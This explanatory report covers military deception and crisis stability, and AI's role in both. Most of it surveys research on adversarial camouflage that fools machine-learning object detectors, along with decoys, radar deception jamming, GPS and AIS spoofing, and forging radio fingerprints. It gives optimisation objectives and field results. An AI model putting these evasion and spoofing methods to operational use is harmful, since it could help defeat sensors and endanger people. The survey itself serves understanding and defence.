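# AI-generated military deception and decoys, and their effects on crisis stability

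## What are military deception and crisis stability?

Military deception means deliberately making an opponent believe something false and act on it to its own disadvantage. Armies have practised it throughout history, with methods such as dummy guns, false radio traffic, feigned retreats and leaked plans. Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a crisis would gain by striking first or fears that the other side would. The idea came out of American nuclear strategy in the 1950s. Deception can affect crisis stability because leaders choose between waiting and striking based on what they believe about the opponent's forces. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now help to produce false images, signals and movements, and armed forces increasingly rely on software to interpret sensor data.

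### Hiding the real and showing the false

Sensors identify a tank or a headquarters by its signature, the pattern of shape, heat, radar echo, sound or radio traffic typical of its kind. A force can hide real assets by suppressing their signatures, or simulate assets by producing signatures where nothing of value stands. A decoy is a real object or emitter built to pass for a more valuable one. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Operations Security and Deception* (2020) combines hiding and simulation in a single principle, "Conceal the real and reveal the false". The British government withdrew its copy on 1 April 2026 as no longer current, so the text shows how the alliance has approached deception but may not match what its staffs use today.

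Hiding something can keep an enemy ignorant without deceiving them. A net that keeps drones from noticing a tank only hides it, but a net over an empty frame is deceptive if it is pitched so that an analyst concludes there is a tank beneath it. The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) treats camouflage and concealment as ways of protecting a force that deception planners also use.

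Forces usually do both at once. In *Train to Lie* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Turner Shaw, an American cavalry officer, describes a Pacific exercise in which Shaw's brigade set up a false command post with physical decoys and radio emitters. A team from the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command found the false post and was ready to jam it. The real post went unnoticed, partly because its staff had given their portable Wi-Fi hotspots misleading names.

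### Ambiguity-increasing and misleading deception

Deceivers also choose between ambiguity-increasing deception, which leaves the opponent unsure which of several possibilities is true, and misleading deception, which makes the opponent confident of one falsehood. The U.S. Army calls misleading deception "ambiguity-decreasing", and the U.S. Marine Corps' *Deception* (2024) uses both terms.

An older U.S. Army manual, *FM 90-2*, shows with a simple example why ambiguity helps an attacker. An attacker can strike either of two places, and the defender has the troops to hold only one. If the defender guesses, the attacker has a one-in-two chance of striking an undefended place. If the attacker persuades the defender that a third place is also under threat, the chance rises to two in three, because the defender can still hold only one. With *n* equally plausible places, the chance is (*n* − 1)/*n*,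 which approaches certainty as *n* grows.

A deception has to be plausible. The planners who disguised the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943 dropped their simulated threats to France and to the islands of Pantelleria and Lampedusa because the Germans would have struggled to believe so many threats at once. The planners had also noticed that if nearly every objective except Sicily appeared to be in danger, the Germans could infer that Sicily was the real target.

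The Normandy landings of June 1944 are the standard example of misleading deception. The Allies knew from intercepted messages that Hitler and most senior German commanders expected an invasion at the Pas de Calais, close to the English coast. Allied planners fed that expectation, and the Germans then struggled to react to the real landings further west. Even this case was a mixture, because the planners threatened many places early on and concentrated on making the Germans sure of the wrong one only in the later phases.

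According to the Army, ambiguity works best on hesitant, risk-averse commanders, because it leads them to delay or to spread their forces thinly. Misleading deception works better on strong-minded commanders, but it is harder to plan, since the deceiver has to know in detail how the enemy's intelligence system reaches its conclusions. An enemy who sees through a misleading deception may also learn the truth from it. In the two-place example, a defender who knows that the threat to one place is false will hold the other. Ambiguity carries less of this risk, because an enemy who discounts one of five threats still has four to weigh.

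### The target is a decision

American doctrine treats changing the enemy's beliefs as a means of changing its actions. The Army's definition of military deception requires enemy decision-makers to take, or fail to take, specific actions that help the friendly mission, so a plan that only changes what they think does not qualify. One sample objective in the Army's 2019 manual is to keep the enemy's armoured reserve out of the way until 36 hours after an attack begins.

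From there the planners work backwards. They ask which commander has the authority to move the reserve, and what that commander would have to believe to leave it in place. They then ask how the commander learns about the battlefield, through what the Army calls conduits, which include spies, reconnaissance aircraft and the news media. Last, the planners arrange events that the conduits will pick up, early enough for the reports to pass through the enemy's analysts and reach the commander in time. On this account the target is normally the commander, and the enemy's sensors are a way to reach them.

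The Army sets out six principles of deception: focus on the decision-maker, a decision as the objective, central control, secrecy, timing, and integration with the real operation. NATO's list also puts the opponent's behaviour first, but it places more emphasis on the opponent's thinking. Planners should reinforce what the opponent already believes, use several channels, and offer a story that the opponent's own sensors can confirm.

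The one American exception to the rule about decisions is deception in support of operations security, which targets foreign intelligence services and tries only to make American intentions harder to read, without trying to prompt a particular enemy action. A state that conceals its missile launchers in peacetime does something similar.

Russia and China have different traditions of military deception. The Russian word *maskirovka* means camouflage or disguise, but the military concept is much broader. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, quote the analyst Morgan Maier, who says its central element is a believable falsehood that conceals the truth. Chinese doctrine promotes feints, false signals and misinformation, and makes commanders responsible for writing their own deception plans, which Western commanders leave to staff officers. Ryan and Singer see a "deception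 gap" that Western forces need to close. Their comparison relies largely on doctrine, however, which does not show how well commanders plan deceptions.

### Magruder's principle and Jones's lemma

American officers also learn a set of maxims, which the Army took from a 1981 Central Intelligence Agency study. *FM 90-2* lists ten and the 2019 manual lists eleven. Two of them matter especially once software interprets the sensor data.

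Magruder's principle is that it is easier to reinforce a belief opponents already hold than to change it. In 1862, during the American Civil War, the Confederate general John Magruder slowed a much larger Union army advancing on Richmond by encouraging its commander, George McClellan, in his belief that the Confederates had more troops than they did. Of 131 historical deceptions in a data set that the U.S. Army used for *FM 90-2*, 110 (84 per cent) played on something the victim already believed, and surprise was more likely in those cases. This is suggestive, but historians can count only the deceptions that left a record, and the compilers concede that some maxims about deception have never been formally tested.

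Even the deceiver may not know whether a deception worked. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies simulated a threat to Norway. Decoded German messages showed no large movement of troops out of the country, and the Allies concluded that the Germans had believed the story. The U.S. Army still counts this as a success in its 2019 manual, although it had concluded in the earlier *FM 90-2* that Hitler would have kept the troops there anyway because he thought Norway was vital.

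Jones's lemma takes its name from R. V. Jones, a British scientist who worked on technical intelligence during the Second World War. Deception becomes harder as the victim gains more channels of information. Within limits, however, the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the likelier the victim is to believe the story. (In the 2019 manual the name has become "Jones' dilemma".)

An exercise in Alaska that Shaw describes shows both halves. Shaw's troops knew that the opposing force used radio detection to tell its drones where to look. They left radios broadcasting in empty country, put heated tents beside them and laid false snowmobile trails around the tents. The opposing force detected the signal and sent a drone, whose operator saw heat and tracks and took the site for a real target. Sometimes the opposing force then launched attack drones at an empty tent. A radio alone would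 probably not have fooled the drone operator. Sensor fusion, which combines reports from several sensors into one picture of what is where, automates this kind of cross-checking. It makes convincing deception harder, but when a deception succeeds anyway, the victim has more reason to be confident in the false picture.

### Crisis stability

Deception can provoke a reaction the deceiver did not intend. The Army warns its planners that an enemy who believes in a false threat can act unpredictably. In an ordinary battle, the deceiver may lose a position as a result, but in a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, the unpredictable act could be a nuclear attack.

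In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) examined how one side might come to attack another when both would prefer peace. He opened with a householder with a gun who comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave, but each may fear that the other is about to shoot, and that the other has the same fear. Schelling asked whether these compounding fears could make a small initial chance of attack grow larger, even when both sides reason carefully.

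The less a state expects to lose by striking first, the less certain its leaders need to be of an enemy attack before striking looks better than waiting. A simple calculation, much cruder than Schelling's own models, illustrates this. Suppose a state expects to lose 100 units if its opponent strikes first, 90 if it strikes first itself, because the opponent could still hit back hard, and nothing if there is no war. If its leaders think the chance that the opponent is about to attack is *p*, their expected loss from waiting is 100 × *p*, so striking looks better only if they are more than 90 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If a first strike could destroy most of the opponent's missiles and reduce the state's loss from 90 units to 30, the threshold would fall to 30 per cent.

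The opponent can make the same calculation. If its leaders see that the other side's threshold is low, they have reason to raise their own estimate of the likelihood of an attack, which gives the first state reason to raise its estimate in turn. The theory identifies the two quantities that matter, which are the advantage of striking first and the fear that the other side will. However, real leaders do not reason with invented numbers, and no war between nuclear-armed states has tested the theory.

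A second-strike force is the nuclear weapons that a state expects to still have after an attack and could use in reply, such as missiles on submarines at sea or on trucks that keep moving. It reduces the advantage of striking first, because an attacker that cannot destroy these weapons cannot escape retaliation.

Early warning is the system of satellites, radars and procedures that detects an attack under way or in preparation. It gives leaders time to respond and also lets them see when no attack is coming, which may be more valuable in a crisis. A false alarm makes the estimate of *p* too high, and a missed attack makes it too low.

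Arms-race stability is a separate condition in which neither side feels pressed to build more or better weapons. It concerns spending and production over years, while crisis stability concerns choices made over hours or days. The same measure can improve one and weaken the other. For example, a state that scatters dummy launchers among its real ones may make its missiles harder to destroy, which makes a crisis more stable, but a rival that can't count the real launchers may build more of its own.

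### Where AI comes in

Most of the AI in this field is machine learning, which is software that adjusts its own settings from examples or trial and error, without a programmer writing out every rule. Three kinds are common.

An object detector finds things in images. Developers train it on thousands of pictures in which people have marked, say, each truck and tank. Given a new picture, it draws a box around each thing it finds and attaches a label and a confidence score. It relies on statistical patterns in the pixels, without any knowledge of what a tank is for, so it can miss a vehicle that a soldier would spot.

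A generative model learns the patterns in a large collection of images, text or recordings and produces new material that resembles them. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulation, and gradually comes to favour those that score well. Developers have used reinforcement learning for games, and it suits problems in which one side manoeuvres against another.

These tools can stand on either side of a deception, and sometimes on neither.

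AI may create the deception, though the target could still be a human analyst looking at a photograph. Ryan and Singer point to generative models that can quickly produce imagery, video, text and even the sounds of military equipment. A program might also choose where to put decoys or how to move a force to mislead an adversary.

AI can be the target of deception. NATO's planners allowed for this in a footnote saying that the decision-maker a deception targets can be a person or an artificial intelligence. This complicates the Army's rule that sensors are only a route to the target, because fooling software that detects, classifies and selects objects for attack directly produces the decision the deceiver wants. The deception may require no AI, only paint, foil or a heater in the right place. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues that AI will on balance help those who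 hide more than those who search.

Deception may also involve no AI. This case is the easiest to misclassify, because deception now often takes place among drones and other advanced machines. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces used uncrewed ground vehicles and drones to take a Russian trench near the village of Lyptsi, and no Ukrainian soldier crossed the line. Ryan and Singer treat the attack as a landmark in robotic warfare, but the deception that preceded it consisted of recordings of Ukrainian voices, played from loudspeakers dropped behind the Russian positions.

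## How does machine learning help hide things from automated detectors?

Camouflage made for the human eye also works, to a degree, against an object detector. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research institute that works for the armed forces, trained a detector on photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they tested it on vehicles under branches or netting. Most of the vehicles were still in plain view, but the detector confused one type with another because the camouflage covered the details that distinguish them.

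Adversarial camouflage is a surface pattern that a computer has adjusted until a detector misses the object or misidentifies it, though a person may still see the object clearly. A pattern that makes software label a tank as a lorry is closer to deception than one that only hides the tank, because it gives the opponent a false report to act on.

### How a computer finds the pattern

Operators usually set a detector to report nothing when its confidence score falls below a threshold, often 0.5. The designer of a pattern tries to push the score below that level. Because the detector is a chain of calculations, a program can work out which small change of colour at each point of the pattern would lower the score most. It makes those changes, recalculates and repeats. Training a detector uses much the same process, but adjusts the detector to suit the pictures instead of adjusting the pattern.

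A pattern that works in one photograph is of little use on a vehicle that cameras may view from any side, so designers average over many conditions. In slightly simplified notation, the objective that Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) use in *R-PGA*, a project on vehicle camouflage, is:

$$\min_{T}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,L\big(F(R(T,c)+B),\;y\big)\,\big]$$

- *T* is the pattern.
- *c* is one viewing condition, meaning a camera angle, a distance and a kind of light, and *C* is the whole range of conditions from which the program draws.
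- *R*(*T*, *c*) is a computer-generated picture of the object wearing the pattern under that condition, and *B* is the background behind it.
- *F* is the detector, so *F*(…) is its output for the finished picture.
- *y* is the correct answer, for example "a car, in this position".
- *L* is a number that gets smaller as the detector's output gets further from the correct answer.
- 𝔼 means the average over all the conditions, and "min" over *T* means choosing the pattern that makes this average as small as possible.

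A pattern with a good average score can still have a serious weakness. Suppose one pattern lowers the detector's score to 0.1 from nine directions but leaves it at 0.9 from the tenth, for an average of 0.18. Another lowers it to 0.3 from every direction. The first pattern is better by the formula, although a drone circling the vehicle would detect it from the tenth direction and would never detect the second. Lou and colleagues therefore make their program concentrate on the conditions in which the pattern does worst.

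Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, describe two more difficulties. A distant vehicle covers fewer pixels than a near one, so the program can use a distant view to adjust only scattered points on the surface. A change that improves the camouflage from the front may also cancel one that improves it from the side.

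### Why a pattern can fool a detector it was not tuned on

Using the formula requires the detector, *F*, but an army will rarely have a copy of its opponent's software. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) calls an attack "white-box" when the attacker knows the model. In a transfer attack, the attacker tunes the pattern on a model it has and hopes the pattern also works on the opponent's.

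The usual explanation for why a pattern designed to fool one detector also fools others is that detectors trained on similar photographs rely on similar visual cues. The results of Lou and colleagues fit this. They tuned a car's pattern on YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, and tested it on five others trained on the same public collection of photographs. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a detector for finding real objects and not reporting false ones. In a simulator, the mean score across all six detectors fell to about 0.07. Two larger and more general models, GLIP and DINO, were much less affected. GLIP's score fell from 0.94 to 0.67, and DINO's from 0.90 to 0.74.

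Designers can also tune a pattern on several detectors at once. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), patches tuned on two detectors made other detectors less accurate too. But a designer cannot know beforehand how well a pattern will transfer to a detector trained on an armed force's own private images.

### Patterns for clothing

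Soldiers are harder to disguise than vehicles because cloth folds and people change posture. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a clothing pattern to hide a person from drone cameras. They tuned it against Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, using computer renderings of people in many poses. Faster R-CNN then missed the person in 93 per cent of cases. Seven other detectors missed the person in between 40 per cent (YOLOv3) and 96 per cent of cases. When the pattern was not tuned for the different sizes at which a person can appear in an image, the rate for Faster R-CNN was 59 per cent.

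The results also depended on which detector was used to tune the pattern. When the team tuned a pattern on YOLOv8 instead, it evaded YOLOv8 in 67 per cent of cases but YOLOv9 in only 14 per cent. The main comparison includes rival patterns but not ordinary clothes, so it is unclear how many of these people the weaker detectors would have missed anyway. The simulated camera stayed between 2 and 18 degrees above the horizontal, unlike a drone hovering overhead.

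The team then printed the pattern on a shirt and trousers and used a drone to film someone wearing them outdoors. They report that the pattern stayed effective as the pose, angle and distance changed. A test on one person is weak evidence, but few of these projects test outdoors with a drone.

Researchers at Fraunhofer, a German applied-research organisation, focused more on making the pattern look like existing camouflage. Their method, in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), starts from a set of seed points and gives each spot on the cloth the colour of the nearest seed. The program may move the seeds but not change the colours, which come from a fixed palette such as woodland or desert. The result resembles the angular "splinter" camouflage that some armies have worn.

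The team put the patterns on the clothes of computer-generated people and compared them with random patterns of the same type and colours, to separate the effect of the tuning from that of wearing camouflage at all. Tuning worked best with a night-time palette, where the average precision of YOLOv10 fell from 0.70 with the random pattern to 0.26 with the tuned one. With the other four palettes it fell by at least 0.32. Across detectors from four generations of the YOLO family, average precision fell by a mean of 0.37, although the most robust model lost only 0.18.

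Changing the colour palette removed almost all of the patterns' effect. This suggests they may work poorly outdoors, where dyes fade, mud sticks and evening light changes colours. The Fraunhofer team tested the patterns only on a computer and does not claim they would hide a real soldier.

### Patterns for vehicles

Most patterns meant to hide vehicles from detectors begin in a driving simulator, where a program can photograph the same car from thousands of positions. Lou and colleagues tested their pattern on 4,320 simulated pictures, with six kinds of weather and light, and the average precision of the detector YOLOv3 fell from 0.53 to 0.02. They then covered a 1:24-scale toy car with printed stickers and took about 1,200 photographs of it. In that test, average precision fell from 0.91 to 0.28.

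In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to repaint vehicles in real photographs, matching the style of their surroundings while lowering a detector's score. The work had funding and co-authors from the U.S. Army's research laboratory. On aerial photographs from New Zealand, the average precision of one detector, Faster R-CNN, fell from 98 per cent to 18 per cent. Precision fell by at least 47 percentage points for detectors not used to tune the generator.

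These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the generator made a new pattern for every photograph, while a real vehicle has to keep the same paint everywhere. The physical test was also limited. The team projected the patterns onto 3D-printed models and photographed them with a smartphone, and the detector's confidence clearly dropped.

Results from simulators, toy cars and printed models show that a detector has a weakness and help compare methods, but they don't establish how well those methods would work in battle. None of these teams tested an adversarial pattern on a military vehicle in the field, or against a detector that an armed force uses.

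### The view from above

The most careful of these studies concerns stickers on vehicle roofs. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, a September study, built the physical constraints into the tuning from the start. ("Near-nadir" means looking almost straight down.) One of those constraints sets a limit on how much detail can reach the camera:

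$$\rho = \frac{R\,g}{s}$$

Here *R* is the number of printed dots across the sticker, *s* is the sticker's width in metres, *g* is the width of ground that one pixel of the image covers, and *ρ* is the number of printed dots that fit across one pixel. With 256 dots across a 2-metre sticker and pixels that each cover 5.6 centimetres, *ρ* is about 7. The camera blends the dots within each pixel into one colour, so finer detail disappears. However sharp the printing, the sticker is only about 36 pixels wide in the image.

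Doubling the camera's height with the same lens doubles the width of ground each pixel covers, so the sticker shrinks to 18 pixels. In the simulator, the best sticker made one network lose the vehicle in 69 per cent of cases between 19 and 30 metres up, but in only 4 per cent between 50 and 63 metres. It also stopped working as the camera moved away from directly overhead. The height limit depends on how much ground each pixel covers rather than on height itself, so a longer lens would restore the detail.

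That network was a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image. The stickers did almost nothing against four ordinary object detectors. Shrestha and colleagues compared each tuned sticker with an untuned one of the same size, because any large sticker hides part of a vehicle. The tuned stickers defeated the detectors in 3 to 7 per cent of cases, and the untuned ones in 1 to 5 per cent. Tuning never added more than 2.6 percentage points. Many published success rates come without such a comparison, so they may be partly due to the sticker simply covering part of the vehicle.

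They also measured how much less effective a pattern becomes when it has to work in many situations. A pattern tuned to a single picture, with no printing constraints, hid the vehicle in that picture, including 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the sticker. A single pattern made for all vehicles, heights and positions hid 6.5 per cent of those pixels. If a small patch hides a whole vehicle in a picture, the pattern may therefore have been made for that picture alone.

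### From the screen to the world

Patterns usually fool detectors less well once they are printed. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patches added to the digital image cut YOLOv3's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55 and Faster R-CNN's from 0.98 to 0.77. When the same patches were printed and placed on real objects, confidence recovered to 0.88 for YOLOv3 and 0.93 for Faster R-CNN.

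Camouflage patterns lose some of their effectiveness when they are printed. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printer's range was about 46 per cent less vivid than the range a pattern designer normally assumes. Simulators also simplify light and materials, and a pattern can depend on quirks of the simulation that do not exist outdoors.

The design that works best in simulation may therefore not work best on a physical object. Among the older methods that Lou and colleagues tested for comparison, GRAC cut YOLOv3's precision to 0.11 in the simulator, against 0.35 for ACTIVE. On the toy car the order reversed, with 0.63 for GRAC and 0.33 for ACTIVE. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found a similar reversal with patches for real cars. On the computer, strips on the ground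 around a car worked best and cut the detector's score by 86 per cent. In real aerial images, a patch on the roof worked better because it stayed visible. Simulating bad weather during tuning did not reliably help.

Some teams report that their patterns still work well when printed, as with Lou and colleagues' toy car and the patches for autonomous driving that transferred between detectors. The gap between simulated and physical results is hard to measure because the physical tests are small. Shrestha and colleagues photographed printed stickers on model vehicles, scaling the distance to match real altitudes. In 21 usable pairs of photographs, the sticker never hid the vehicle. With no successes in 21 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/21), at 95 per cent confidence). The success rate in the simulator was 12.1 per cent, so the test was too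 small to show whether the simulator was wrong.

### What defeats these patterns

Adversarial patches can become less effective with distance, brighter light or movement. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 printed patches and found that a detector's precision recovered from 60 to 85 per cent as the camera moved back to 9 metres. Brighter light also weakened the patches. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), patches on real people failed in most of the harder cases, in which the wearer shifted or rotated relative to the camera.

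Movement makes hiding harder because the camera gets many chances to detect a person. If a pattern worked in 93 per cent of video frames, and each frame were an independent chance, a person would get through 30 frames undetected only about 11 per cent of the time. The real odds would be better because successive frames resemble each other, but a high success rate per frame still doesn't guarantee that someone can cross a field undetected. A vehicle painted to match its surroundings also no longer matches once it leaves them.

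A pattern of colours does not cool an engine or change the radar echo of a steel hull, so combining cameras with heat sensors or radar is a good defence against a pattern designed only for cameras. However, clothing can be designed to fool visible and thermal cameras at once. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026), five volunteers wore such clothing, and across 116 videos it evaded several detectors that combine visible and thermal images. None of the experiments described here included radar.

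Defenders can retrain a detector by adding correctly labelled pictures of the patterns to its training material. In the general form of this method, called adversarial training, a program repeatedly searches for the alterations that most confuse the detector and trains the detector on them. In *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025), adversarial training was the best of five defences against a vehicle pattern, but the pattern still succeeded at least 75.6 per cent of the time.

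A defender can respond more directly by training its detector on examples of the particular camouflage in use. The best evidence comes from Stein and colleagues, who studied ordinary camouflage. They used image generators to add branches and nets to their existing photographs, retrained the detector on the altered images, and tested it on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. Its score rose by 20.1 points out of 100 for foliage and 14.4 for netting. It rose by only 4.4 points for multi-spectral covers, which suppress heat and radar signatures as well as visible ones, and the team first had to adapt the generator using 14 real examples. A defender may therefore not need to capture many examples before adapting, at least when the camouflage is easy to imitate. An opponent can then tune a new pattern against the retrained detector if it can get a copy of that detector or a similar one.

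Other defences try to find the patch in an image and remove it before the detector runs. One such method did well on digital images but poorly on photographs of printed patches, because it sometimes mistook people for patches.

Many tuned patterns are garish, and a person reviewing the image will notice something odd, so Yan and colleagues, Fang and colleagues and the Fraunhofer team try to keep their patterns close to natural or military colours. Fang and colleagues asked volunteers which of three methods best blended a vehicle with the scenery it was meant to match. Volunteers chose the team's own method 53 per cent of the time in one version and 85 per cent in another. The test measured how well the style matched, not whether a trained analyst would overlook the vehicle.

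How well human review works also depends on where it comes in the process. The Fraunhofer team points out that detectors often come first and alert the operators who decide what to do. If operators look only at the images the software flags, they will never see the vehicles it missed. To catch those, someone has to check a share of the unflagged images.

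## How are decoys and false signals made, and what does AI add?

Unlike adversarial camouflage, which keeps a detector from registering something real, decoys and false signals produce false detections. Each of these techniques imitates what one kind of sensor measures, and most are older than machine learning.

### Shape and heat

A camera records shape, size, colour and shadow, and a model made of wood or inflated plastic can reproduce all four. In 1944 and 1945 an American unit of about 1,000 soldiers, the "Ghost Army", used inflatable tanks and guns to mislead German aerial reconnaissance, according to *Why the Army Needs Deception Groups*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS. Both sides in the war in Ukraine now use similar models. In Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026), the analyst Michael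 Kofman attributes the growing role of decoys to drones, which have made large equipment very hard to hide.

A decoy's placement matters as well as its appearance. Ukrainian drone operators have found dummy Russian launchers in plain view near real equipment that was much better concealed, according to Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*. An operator who finds the dummy may stop searching before finding the real equipment.

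A thermal camera records differences in temperature, so a cold plastic tank looks wrong beside a vehicle whose engine has been running. Gauss, a Chinese manufacturer, advertises inflatables that imitate the appearance, heat and radio signals of real equipment. It also sells inflatable hangars and shelters that give off heat, so that there appears to be a vehicle inside without anyone having to build one. Gauss's claims are advertising and would need testing. Brüggmann (2026), in the German newspaper article *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, writes that Russia's inflatables can imitate heat and radio signals and fool radar.

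An engine warms up before a vehicle moves and cools after it stops, so a decoy that stays at one temperature all day will eventually look suspicious. The CSIS essay proposes false vehicle parks that appear to warm up shortly before a simulated attack.

### Radar echoes

A radar sends out a radio pulse and times the echo to find the distance to a target. The strength of the echo, corrected for distance, gives a rough idea of the target's size. But the strength also depends on shape and material, so a small object can return a strong echo.

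A Luneburg lens is a ball that bends incoming radar waves to a point on its far side, where a reflecting surface sends them back the way they came. The radar gets back most of the energy that would otherwise pass through a small drone or scatter away from it. Russia's foam Gerbera and wooden Parodiya drones both carry such a lens, according to *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026). Their echoes are close enough to those of armed Shahed drones that Ukrainian defenders have to treat them as a threat.

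Thin plastic reflects little radar, so an ordinary inflatable decoy barely shows up in radar-satellite images. The Russian company Rusbal now treats the skin of its inflatables to give a believable radar echo. Intelligence Online's *Le renseignement militaire ukrainien sollicite Iceye face aux nouveaux leurres radar russes* (September 2026) reported that Ukraine's military intelligence service was finding more false targets in its radar-satellite images and blamed a new generation of Russian decoys. The service asked Iceye, the Finnish company that supplies the images, about other ways of collecting them. This is better evidence than a manufacturer's brochure because it comes from the side that the decoys deceived.

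Some decoys fly, such as the American ADM-160, which is launched from an aircraft in flight and makes enemy radars track aircraft that do not exist (Griessel, 2026, *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets*). Flying decoys can swamp a defence with false targets, draw missiles away from a real aircraft, or provoke a response that reveals what the defender's air defences can do. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) links wreckage found around Iran to American monitoring of Iran's air defences.

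### Replaying a radar pulse

A jammer can also transmit a false echo. Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025), in *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*, trace the modern method to the 1990s, when engineers developed a digital memory that could record a radar pulse and replay it almost perfectly. The jammer records the pulse, alters it and sends it back. The radar searches for copies of its own pulse, so it registers the replay as another target.

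The delay that the jammer adds determines where the false target appears:

$$R_{\text{false}} = R_{\text{jammer}} + \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

Here *R*<sub>jammer</sub> is the distance from the radar to the jammer, Δ*t* is the added delay and *c* is the speed of light. The formula divides by two because the radar assumes the pulse travelled out and back. A delay of 10 microseconds puts the false target 1.5 kilometres behind the jammer.

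The jammer can also give the false target a speed. A moving object slightly shifts the frequency of its echo, by 2*v*/*λ*, where *v* is its speed towards the radar and *λ* is the wavelength. For a radar with a 3-centimetre wavelength, a shift of 20 kilohertz corresponds to 300 metres per second, about the speed of a fast jet.

The false echo only has to be strong enough for the radar to detect and can be weaker than the real one. Noise jamming takes more power because the noise has to drown out the real echo. A deception jammer can fill the radar's display with false targets by sending many copies of the radar's pulse with different delays. It can also protect an aircraft that a radar is already tracking. The jammer first sends a copy that coincides with the aircraft's own echo, then gradually lengthens the delay so that the radar follows the copy and loses the aircraft.

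The method has limits. If the jammer copies the pulse that has just arrived, the copy always reaches the radar after the real echo, so the false target appears behind the jammer. To place one in front, the jammer has to replay an earlier pulse before the next one arrives, which fails if the radar changes its pulse each time. Many radars add up the echoes of a series of pulses, and a false target fades unless its copies stay in step with one another. The digital memory also leaves faint distortions in the signal, which a radar can look for.

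### Radio traffic

Listeners who can't understand radio traffic can still learn a lot from where the transmitters are, when they are active and which ones answer each other. A false headquarters therefore needs radio traffic with a believable pattern. The Ghost Army imitated the radio networks of whole divisions. In the 1991 Gulf War, about 400 U.S. Marines used mock radio traffic, small manoeuvres and artillery raids to pass for a division.

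Radio can also lure an enemy into a fight. During the Vietnam War, American F-4 fighters copied the radio chatter of the less agile F-105 fighter-bombers and carried the same jamming pods. North Vietnamese pilots took off expecting easy targets. The Americans shot down seven of their aircraft and lost none, according to Posey and Zesinger's *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (2025).

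Companies now sell equipment that makes false signals. *Mockingbird vs. Russian Intelligence* (Safronov, 2026) describes an emitter from the Estonian company Clarum Electronic Systems. The company says the emitter can imitate radars, missile launchers and command posts at frequencies from 30 megahertz to 40 gigahertz. It also says the emitter can imitate a large jet-powered drone when mounted on a small drone, and a warship when mounted on an uncrewed boat.

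### False positions

Spoofing is sending a false signal that a receiver accepts as genuine. A GPS or other satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. Counterfeit signals with altered timing make it calculate the wrong position. An error of one microsecond in a signal's travel time changes the apparent distance to that satellite by 300 metres. Encrypted military signals are harder to counterfeit, but an opponent may still be able to record and replay them.

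Ships broadcast their identity, position and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to help avoid collisions. Each ship reports its own position, and nothing in the message proves who sent it, so a false message can show a warship far from its real position or invent one altogether. If a ship's GPS receiver accepts a false position, the ship can also broadcast that position without its crew knowing. False messages deceive people who rely on AIS, but radar or a satellite image can show that the sea at the reported position is empty.

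### What AI adds

Machine learning could help a deceiver learn signatures from recordings, produce varied copies of them, respond to an unfamiliar sensor and coordinate many decoys. The evidence for these uses comes mostly from laboratory experiments and simulations.

The strongest experiment is about learning a signature. Two radios of the same model differ slightly because of manufacturing imperfections, and a neural network can learn to tell them apart by these "fingerprints". A listener could use such a network to notice that a false headquarters has different radios from the real one. In *Replicating the Signature*, Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026) tried to forge the fingerprints of 31 Bluetooth devices of the same model. They trained a network to estimate eight imperfections from a recording. The network wasn't given the correct values. It learned by rebuilding the signal from its estimates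 and comparing the result with the recording. They then added the estimated imperfections to new messages.

The forger used a different receiver and had no access to the network that identified the devices. With 12 devices to tell apart, the network classified the forgery as the intended device more than 97 per cent of the time, against about 8 per cent for random guessing. With all 31 devices, the rate fell to between 39.6 and 50.3 per cent, against about 3 per cent for guessing. The researchers fed the signals straight into the network in these tests. When they transmitted the signals over 1.5 to 7 metres, the success rate dropped as the signal weakened, though correcting for their own transmitter's distortions recovered up to 20 per cent. A network that used moment-to-moment changes in the signal's phase resisted the forgeries best.

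Bluetooth signals across a room are very different from military radio signals across a front. However, an army copying its own headquarters has the advantage that it can record its own radios as often and as closely as it likes.

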